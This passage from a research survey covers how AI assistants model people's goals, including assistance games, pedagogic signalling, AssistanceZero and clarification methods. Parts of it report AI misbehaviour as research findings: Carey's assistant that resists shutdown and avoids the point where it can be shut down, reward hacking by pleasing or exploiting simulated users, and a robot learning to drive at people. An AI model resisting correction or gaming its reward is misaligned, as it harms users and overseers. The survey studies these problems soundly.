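piKL itself was tested on a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, in which players cannot send messages. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. Both results come from games with a known objective and expert play to imitate, so they are weaker evidence of how well the method would model a confused person in a kitchen.

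### Language models as people

Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, an attempt to model human choice in general, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The training is a form of behaviour cloning. It maximises the probability of the words that record a participant's choices and ignores errors in predicting the rest of the text. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

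Critics question what this success means. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. They argue that a model without human limits is not a theory of human thought. Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it generated choices itself. Predicting a person's next choice is easier because the model is given the person's actual earlier choices. In a full simulation, it works from its own earlier choices instead, so errors can build up.

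Binz and colleagues' paper partly answers the complaint about theory. They used Centaur to find predictable choices that a simple theory had missed, then revised the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Centaur can therefore help researchers find an explanation, even though it isn't one itself. This doesn't answer the objection to using Centaur as a substitute for participants.

Developers also use language models to simulate chatbot users. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous and colleagues trained a model on the user's side of real conversations. GPT-4o succeeded on 74.6% of maths and coding tasks when an ordinary chatbot was told to play the user, but on 57.4% when the trained model played the user. Simulating users with an ordinary chatbot may therefore make real users seem easier to help than they are.

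Simulations of particular people can do well on surveys. *Amadeus* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who gave language models interviews and survey answers from real people. On new survey questions, the models matched people's answers 86% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would match about 69%. Answering a survey is quite different from acting in a shared kitchen, where each action changes the situation.

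*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for a task in which a person and a robot build a structure together, but each sees only their own two-dimensional picture of the target. For every picture the person might have, a language model suggests what the person would do and compares this with their actual moves. The result replaces the behavioural model in Bayes' rule. The language model is not trained for this task, so the approach has no training objective of its own to make the probabilities accurate.

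In a pilot study, five graduate students needed fewer steps and trusted the robot more with this system than with a version that did not infer their goal. The study was very small, and needing fewer steps does not prove that the language model predicted people well.

### When the assistant changes what people do

Most of these models learn from people acting alone or with other people, but people can behave differently with an AI assistant. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people who played *Overcooked* with an AI seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to keep out of the way of an AI cook that did not give way, which the models trained to imitate people could not do.

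An assistant trained with a clone can also learn to exploit the clone's errors. If a clone wrongly predicts that people always step aside when a robot approaches, a robot trained with it will learn to drive straight at people. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people as they interact with the current assistant, retraining the clone on those recordings, and repeating. This replaces guesses about how people respond to the assistant with evidence, but each new version of the assistant may change their behaviour again.

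### Predicting actions without knowing goals

Even a model that perfectly predicts what a person will do does not show what they want. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners, the network that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about the goal. The problem did not arise in the *Overcooked* experiments because the AI's objective was the game's score.

An assistant can use cloning to infer goals if each recording includes the person's goal. The clone then learns $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of an action given the situation and the goal $g$, which is the likelihood needed for Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to fetch a mug and another 100 to fetch a plate, and 90 in each group first walk to the light switch. The clone learns that this walk is equally likely under either goal, so the assistant's belief stays at 50% and it asks the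 person which one they want. But the assistant can recognise only the goals that the researchers included, and people who fetch a mug because a researcher asked them to may not behave like people who want tea.

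## What changes when the person also reasons about the machine?

A person who knows that the robot is trying to guess their goal may act partly to inform it. In a kitchen, for example, they might hold up a teabag before walking to the cupboard for a mug. A model of a person acting alone would treat this as a wasted step because it doesn't bring the mug any closer, but the gesture can give the robot more information about the goal than the whole walk would.

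### The assistance game

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) described assistance as a hidden-goal MDP, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the idea further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The person has a goal from a known list. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns acting. The person follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action based on the current state and the goal. The rule may be poor, but it does not change in response to the assistant.

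Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Researchers now usually call the result an assistance game. It begins with a random draw of θ, which describes what the person wants, from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees the result. Both players then receive the same reward, which depends on θ, the state and both of their actions. The aim is to find the pair of policies that maximises

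$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $H$ stands for the person and $R$, as a superscript, for the assistant. Sharing a reward does not mean copying the person's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning. It should help them get coffee, not want coffee itself.

If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues (2020) in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

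A person who adapts to the robot has no fixed policy to put into the POMDP, because their policy and the robot's depend on each other. The person will hold up the teabag only if they expect the robot to interpret the gesture correctly, and the robot can do that only if it has a model of how such a person behaves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this problem for cases where the players can agree on both policies beforehand. They imagined a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the person a rule listing an action for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative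 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational, but it still needs a description of how the person responds, and a real person may not follow the agreed policy.

### Paperclips and staples

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a two-move game. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. The assistant sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

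Working alone, the person would make two clips whenever θ is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below. If the assistant expects this and sees two clips, it can infer only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It then makes 90 clips, the best choice for the average value, 0.75. The person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the assistant responds to one of each by making 50 of each.

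A person who foresees these responses will compare the totals:

| Person makes | Assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two clips | 90 clips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Two clips are best only if 92θ is more than 51, or θ is above 0.554. Two staples are best only if θ is below 0.446. In between, the person should make one of each. At θ = 0.52, for example, making one of each instead of two clips loses 0.04 on the person's own move but raises the value of what the assistant makes from 46.8 to 50.

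The assistant has no reason to change its responses. Two clips now imply an average θ of 0.777, for which 90 clips are still best, and one of each implies an average of 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only slightly in this game, from 69 to about 69.3.

The players must also use the same code. Suppose two staples meant "make clips" and two clips meant "make staples". This reversed code is also an equilibrium, and a person who values only clips would get 90 with it, compared with 92 with the natural code. But if this person used the natural code and the assistant used the reversed one, the person would get only the two clips they made themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would settle on the same code.

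A person is pedagogic if they choose actions partly to teach the assistant, and literal if they only pursue their goal. A pragmatic assistant interprets the person's actions as teaching, while a literal assistant interprets them as if the person were acting alone.

Even a literal assistant can benefit from a pedagogic person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions and an assistant that used maximum entropy IRL. In one example, the literal demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, while the pedagogic one visited both high-reward areas. Overall, the assistant lost significantly less reward after pedagogic demonstrations than after literal ones.

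### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to treat a pedagogic person as literal or a literal person as pedagogic. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person still walks on the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

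Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers its confidence to 33%. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot has become certain based on a choice that may have been made at random. A literal robot watching a teacher makes the opposite mistake and stays unsure when it could have been certain.

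Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot, which wrongly assumes the person isn't trying to teach it, never does worse than a robot that wrongly assumes the person is. The table ranks the four pairings of person and robot by their shared payoff, from highest to lowest.

| Person | Assistant | Why the payoff is at least as high as in the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person |
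| Pedagogic | Literal | The proof assumes that teaching does not make things worse with a literal assistant |
| Literal | Literal | The literal assistant is by definition the best partner for a literal person |
| Literal | Pragmatic | (lowest payoff) |

A test of the theorem used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Participants walked across a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. The literal group earned points only for their own walk, while the teaching group knew that a learner would see their walk and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with the literal group than a literal assistant did with the teaching group. But the literal assistant also inferred the rewards slightly more accurately from the teaching group than the pragmatic assistant did,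 though this difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of teachers, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal assistant's. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between real teachers and the model.

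A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of nine observations. One model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but under Bayes' rule it assigns the true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. A model can become more accurate by predicting details of behaviour that don't help distinguish between goals.

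### When the assistant is the one with something to explain

In an assistance game, the person has private information that the assistant has to discover. Research on planning often studies the reverse case, in which the assistant knows something that makes its behaviour look odd to the person. Kambhampati, working with Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and others, gives the assistant both its own model of the task, $M^R$, and an estimate of the model the person attributes to it, $M^R_h$.

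Behaviour is explicable if it is close to what the person expects. We can write the assistant's problem as choosing a plan π that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi; M^R) + \lambda\, \text{distance}(\pi, \pi')$$

where π′ is the plan that $M^R_h$ predicts and λ sets how much surprising the person matters. In the search-and-rescue example from the first section, suppose the expected route takes 25 minutes, including the time to clear the debris, and the detour takes 14. If surprising the commander counts as 5 minutes, the robot should take the detour, but if it counts as 12, it should clear the debris.

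The robot can also explain itself. If a one-minute message removes the surprise, the detour and message together take 15 minutes, which is better than either silent option. Kambhampati uses the term model reconciliation for finding the smallest sufficient correction to $M^R_h$. The robot's map might differ from the commander's in 20 places, which allows about a million sets of corrections, but only the blocked path matters here. The robot can also combine the two approaches by taking a slightly slower route that needs a shorter explanation.

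Kambhampati reports studies in which people gave each other explanations of this kind and needed fewer of them when behaviour was explicable. The method depends on a good estimate of what the person believes. That is reasonable to assume when the commander and the robot start with the same map, but visitors to a kitchen may have very different ideas about what a robot can do. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) found a similar gap in systems that correct a person's own view of a task, since the ones it reviewed all assumed that the assistant's model of the person was accurate.

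### Beliefs about beliefs

An assistant that estimates what the commander expects has a belief about a belief. The commander may have a belief about that estimate, and so on without end. An interactive POMDP represents this by including a model of the other player in the hidden state. At level 0, a player has beliefs only about the physical world. At each higher level, a player also has beliefs about another player who reasons one level lower.

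The number of possible beliefs grows extremely fast with each level of reasoning about the other's beliefs. Suppose the robot can assign only eleven probabilities to cupboard A, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. If the person's belief about that probability also uses steps of a tenth, it can take 184,756 forms. The robot's belief about the person's belief, in the same steps, can then take about 10⁴⁶ forms.

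Designers therefore stop after a level or two of nested reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues note that people rarely reason through many levels, and that most existing systems avoid deep nesting. Milli and Dragan's results give another reason to stop early, since each extra level adds an assumption about the person that may be false.

Assistance games avoid the regress by assuming that both players know the prior and each other's policies. The person can then calculate the assistant's belief exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the reward parameters θ, the current state and this belief. Real people do not know the assistant's prior, and without that assumption the regress returns.

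### Agreement in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which stopping early loses nothing. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

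Suppose the robot's initial belief in A is 0.2. A literal person who wants A places a block at the side, but one who wants B does so half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises a literal robot's belief in A only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.33$$

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it places its block on top and completes B. If the person starts with a block on top, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. Someone who wants A can't get it from this robot, however rational they are. The same happens whenever the initial belief in A is below one third.

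A pedagogic person considers how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond. With β = 1 for that imagined robot, a person who wants B expects 1.76 from placing a block on top and 1.32 from placing it at the side, because a block on top leaves the robot in no doubt that they want B. They therefore place it on top, while a person who wants A still places theirs at the side. A pragmatic robot that accounts for this can treat a block at the side as a clear sign of A, whatever its initial belief.

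Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies under three conditions:

- Every goal has its own signal, so no action is best for a pedagogic person under two different goals.
- Signalling is free, so the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players choose the best action with near certainty, and the person reasons as the robot assumes.

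The paperclip game fails the test because it has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ, and the signal at θ = 0.52 loses 0.04. For games with finitely many goals, a simple algorithm checks the first two conditions in time proportional to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions.

The requirement of near certainty is hard to meet. In the block example, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A to 0.71 if the person's own β is 5. If β is 1, the belief reaches only 0.31, and the robot still builds B.

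The example also shows why Milli and Dragan's warning matters. The table gives the chance of ending up with the wrong shape if 20% of people want A and nobody makes random errors.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 20% | 40% |
| Pedagogic person | 20% | 0% |

The literal robot fails everyone who wants A, while the pragmatic robot fails the half of literal people wanting B who place a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue, in response to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Here, that is true for anyone who knows the code, since they can get either shape. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested this only with calculations for this one example, which don't show whether people would work out the code without being told.

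### Objections to assistance games

Supporters argue that an assistant in such a game has a reason to accept correction because, if it is unsure what the person wants, an instruction to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this holds only if the assistant's prior and reward model are correct.

In one of his examples, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant can earn a safe reward of 1 or start a task worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty assistant values the task at 2 or 54, both more than the safe reward. No evidence about θ can change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which makes the average result negative whatever the person does.

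Carey's remedy is to make the assistant obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. In this example, the person can then achieve an average of 0.9. But the faulty assistant will avoid the point where the person can shut it down if it is able to. He therefore treats the override as a necessary safeguard that still needs work.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It has reason to listen to people about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, and once it learns the colour it has no reason to listen at all. The objection concerns assistants whose model is wrong, so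 a supporter can't answer it by pointing out that an assistant with a correct model serves people well by overriding a mistaken order.

A wrong prior does less harm if it includes the true goal. The pragmatic robot in the block example can recover as long as it initially gives A a probability above zero. If the person wants a third shape that is not on the robot's list, they cannot convey this by placing a block anywhere.

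In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant tries to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens next, so that the person can reach a wide range of outcomes. This method needs no list of possible goals or prior over them, but someone who wants the table laid may prefer having that done to having more options.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that assistance games improve on standard IRL but objects that they allow for uncertainty only about which utility function a person has, not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent what people value. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition partly answers this objection by letting θ be any information that defines the goal, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass, though the game still has to turn that information into a single score.

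The standard game also assumes that the person knows θ from the start, which is not true of someone still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who learn the value of several options by trying them. An assistant with the correct model of how they learn improved results for all four suboptimal learning rules tested. An assistant that assumed they already knew what they wanted, and erred only at random, sometimes left them worse off than they were without help.

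## Can an assistant plan over a very large number of possible goals?

The probabilities in an assistant's belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many beliefs to plan for. Rounding the probabilities doesn't help much when there are many goals. If we allow only multiples of a tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals, 92,378 over ten and about 43 trillion over a hundred.

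### Why exact planning fails

Planning the best help for someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Planning over a limited number of steps in a general POMDP is no harder. Fern and colleagues proved that planning assistance is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain.

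The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting switches, and the person sets theirs at random. Each possible goal is a condition such as "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", and the assistant doesn't learn which condition matters until the end. To be sure of success, it must satisfy every condition, whatever the person does. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

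Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. By contrast, someone who wants a mug usually reveals this early by walking towards the mugs.

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) shows why a greedy policy works well when wrong help does no harm. Suppose an assistant opens one door before each of a person's moves. If the person wants that door, they save some effort, and if not, they ignore it and open another. The greedy assistant opens the door that suits the most probable group of remaining goals. Each wrong door then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so a goal $g$ with prior probability $P(g)$ leads to at most $\log_2(1/P(g))$ mistakes. With 1,024 equally likely goals, that is at most ten wrong doors. But the policy depends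 on the person being competent, because one mistaken move by them can permanently rule out their true goal.

### A guaranteed 63%

Fern and Tadepalli took the person's policy as given. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how well both players can learn to work together. In their version of the assistance game, the person's goal θ may change from round to round. In each round the person takes one action, the assistant responds with one, and both see the reward $r$. After $T$ rounds, their regret is

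$$\alpha \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t; \theta_t)$$

The first term is a fraction α of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have received. The second is the reward the players actually received.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, efficient algorithms can keep this regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so in the long run the pair averages at least 63% of the best possible reward. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. RP = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one with the help of random choices.

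A small example helps explain the 63%. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and its designer chooses which tray each button brings. Tray 1 suits meals 1 to 4, tray 2 suits meals 5 to 8, and tray 3 suits meals 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. A quick method picks the tray that suits the most meals, then the one that adds the most new meals. It picks tray 3 first and covers seven meals in total, but trays 1 and 2 together cover eight.

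With $k$ buttons, each pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original, which is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or 37%, for many. So the picks achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than this in general is NP-hard. Guaranteeing that an assistant beats 63% is also NP-hard, because a method that did so would beat 63% on the button problem too. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate algorithm than this quick method because the person's signals can also earn reward in their games.

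The 63% is a worst case, and many tasks will allow more. But the guarantee holds only if the person also runs a learning algorithm, one that plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, so that the assistant can keep up. Goals may change between rounds, but the guarantee doesn't hold if they change in response to what the players do. The running time also grows with the number of goals, so the method can't be used when there are too many goals to list.

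### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees of this kind to handle far more goals. In their version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, the person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. This allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, each a possible goal, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

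If all these houses were equally likely, Fern and Tadepalli's limit would be about 1,330 mistakes, more than there are positions on the site. But real houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had designed, and kept some for testing.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method for improving a policy. PPO easily learned to build a house from a blueprint, but as an assistant without one it learned to do almost nothing. If a block has a probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns an average reward of $2p - 1$, so guessing loses reward on average whenever $p$ is below one half. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that touching blocks lowers them. The rewards are also noisy because they depend on the person's actions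 as well as the assistant's.

The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes the history of the game so far, $h$, and produces four outputs.

| Output | What it estimates | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probability of each action the assistant could take | The actions that the tree search favoured |
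| Value | Total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Goal | Probability of each block type at each position | The true house |
| Person's action | Probability of each action the person could take next | What the simulated person did |

The goal output makes the huge number of possible houses manageable by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to score an action, because the reward adds up block by block. If stone has a 70% chance of being right at some position, placing it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Separate probabilities cannot represent that the walls are either all stone or all wood, but once the person places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

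To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures. At each step of a simulation, it picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average return in earlier simulations, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy output and that the search has rarely tried. The program then draws the person's response from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the predicted blocks. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the value output to estimate the reward from that point on. The assistant is more likely to take actions that the search tried more often.

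Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated person, cloned from real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One adjustment to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could encourage it to stop the person from building. Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well without its tree search, so the search mattered only during training.

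### Choosing a simulated player

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated player may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two maximised the reward, three were clones of recorded players, and three used piKL, which adds planning to a clone. The table shows the two reward-maximising models, along with the clone and piKL models that used all the recordings.

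| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

Cross entropy is the average log loss on the players' actual actions, so lower is better. A value of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, while 6.85 corresponds to about one in 900 and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The PPO model, which did worst, approximates the Boltzmann-rational model.

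The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors added up. piKL predicted almost as well. It also built at about human speed, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues had that speed in mind when they chose how much planning to add. The piKL models also produced the assistants that worked best across all eight simulated players, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst.

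All the recordings came from five people, who played 18 games between them. In half of these games, an experienced player helped.

### Sixteen real players

In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the experienced helper, and with a human expert. The order of these four rounds varied, and nobody told them which assistant was which. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

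Players were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. A broken block is evidence about the house, so it changes the assistant's predictions for the surrounding blocks.

The imitator was a weak baseline because, after being trained to predict a simulated builder, it had only nine games of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a full comparison with RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but not that they beat RLHF.

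It also covers only one game, in which each goal is a fixed blueprint. The training program can check every block against the blueprint, and the player can look at the blueprint at any time. Someone who wants help with an essay has no comparable blueprint.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot in the same way. The messages are the actions, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the conversation completed the task. The judge knows the real task, so the chatbot gains nothing by fooling the user.

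*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without any training. Its system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a question or act. It keeps a few written guesses about what the user wants, each with a weight, and uses a language model to simulate how the user would respond to a question or a first attempt. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the user's extra effort.

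Suppose a correct result is worth 1, the assistant's best guess is right 60% of the time, and having the user answer a question or correct a mistake subtracts 0.2. If the first attempt is final, acting on the guess is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.8. If the user can correct a wrong attempt, acting is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the assistant should act without asking. In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked less when users could correct it.

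In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Part of REVOIR's advantage came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt; without them, it satisfied about 50%. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

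REVOIR's guesses can help only if one is close to the truth. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the list of goals grow and change during the conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". A language model proposes goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

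On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking found the right answer every time when the list included it, compared with 56% to 63% for simpler prompts. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the alternatives. In this small test, the model had more trouble proposing the right goal than recognising it. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that did not track goals, though it used somewhat more computation.

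*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not use goals. Its coding assistant writes the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold, and leaves the less predictable decisions to the programmer. If each word has a 90% chance and the threshold is 50%, the assistant stops after six words.

Other projects train assistants through whole conversations with simulated users but define success differently. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) compares the user's final answer with a known correct one. It also lets the assistant cover several interpretations in one reply instead of asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards each question according to how much it helps. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward is the simulated user's own rating,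 so an assistant can again earn reward by pleasing the user without helping them.

An assistant can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulated user it trains with. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports an assistant that learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the overly cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal each time. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns more broadly that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may adapt to that model's narrow range of behaviour and do badly with real people.

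## What can a system do when its model of the person is wrong?

If the person in the kitchen takes three steps left, an assistant that assumes β = 1 assigns a 95.3% probability to their wanting cupboard A. If the person's true β is 0.2, that probability should be only 64.6%.

Both figures come from the same formula. With even starting odds and a difference of 1 between the Q-values of the two directions, the odds after $n$ more steps left than right are

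$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\beta n}$$

After three steps, the odds in favour of cupboard A are 20 to 1 if β is 1 and 1.8 to 1 if β is 0.2. Any positive β favours A, so a wrong positive value changes only how much each step counts as evidence. At β = 0.2, it would take 15 steps to reach 20 to 1, but the cupboard is only three steps away.

If the starting odds are uneven, a wrong β can also change which hypothesis the assistant considers most likely. An assistant that starts with a 20% belief in A reaches 83% after three steps if it assumes β = 1, but only 31% if it assumes β = 0.2.

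An overconfident assistant may fetch an item when it should have asked. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless does not rule this out, because the result assumes unlimited data and this assistant has seen only three steps.

### Estimating β along the way

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β in advance, using tasks with known rewards. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, estimated it while the person was moving. They treated β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior, not of how rational the person is. For example, walking around a coffee spill is sensible, but it looks like a mistake if the robot's model doesn't include the spill.

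The robot can estimate β and the goal $g$ together by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta, g) \propto \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \beta, g)\; b_t(\beta, g)$$

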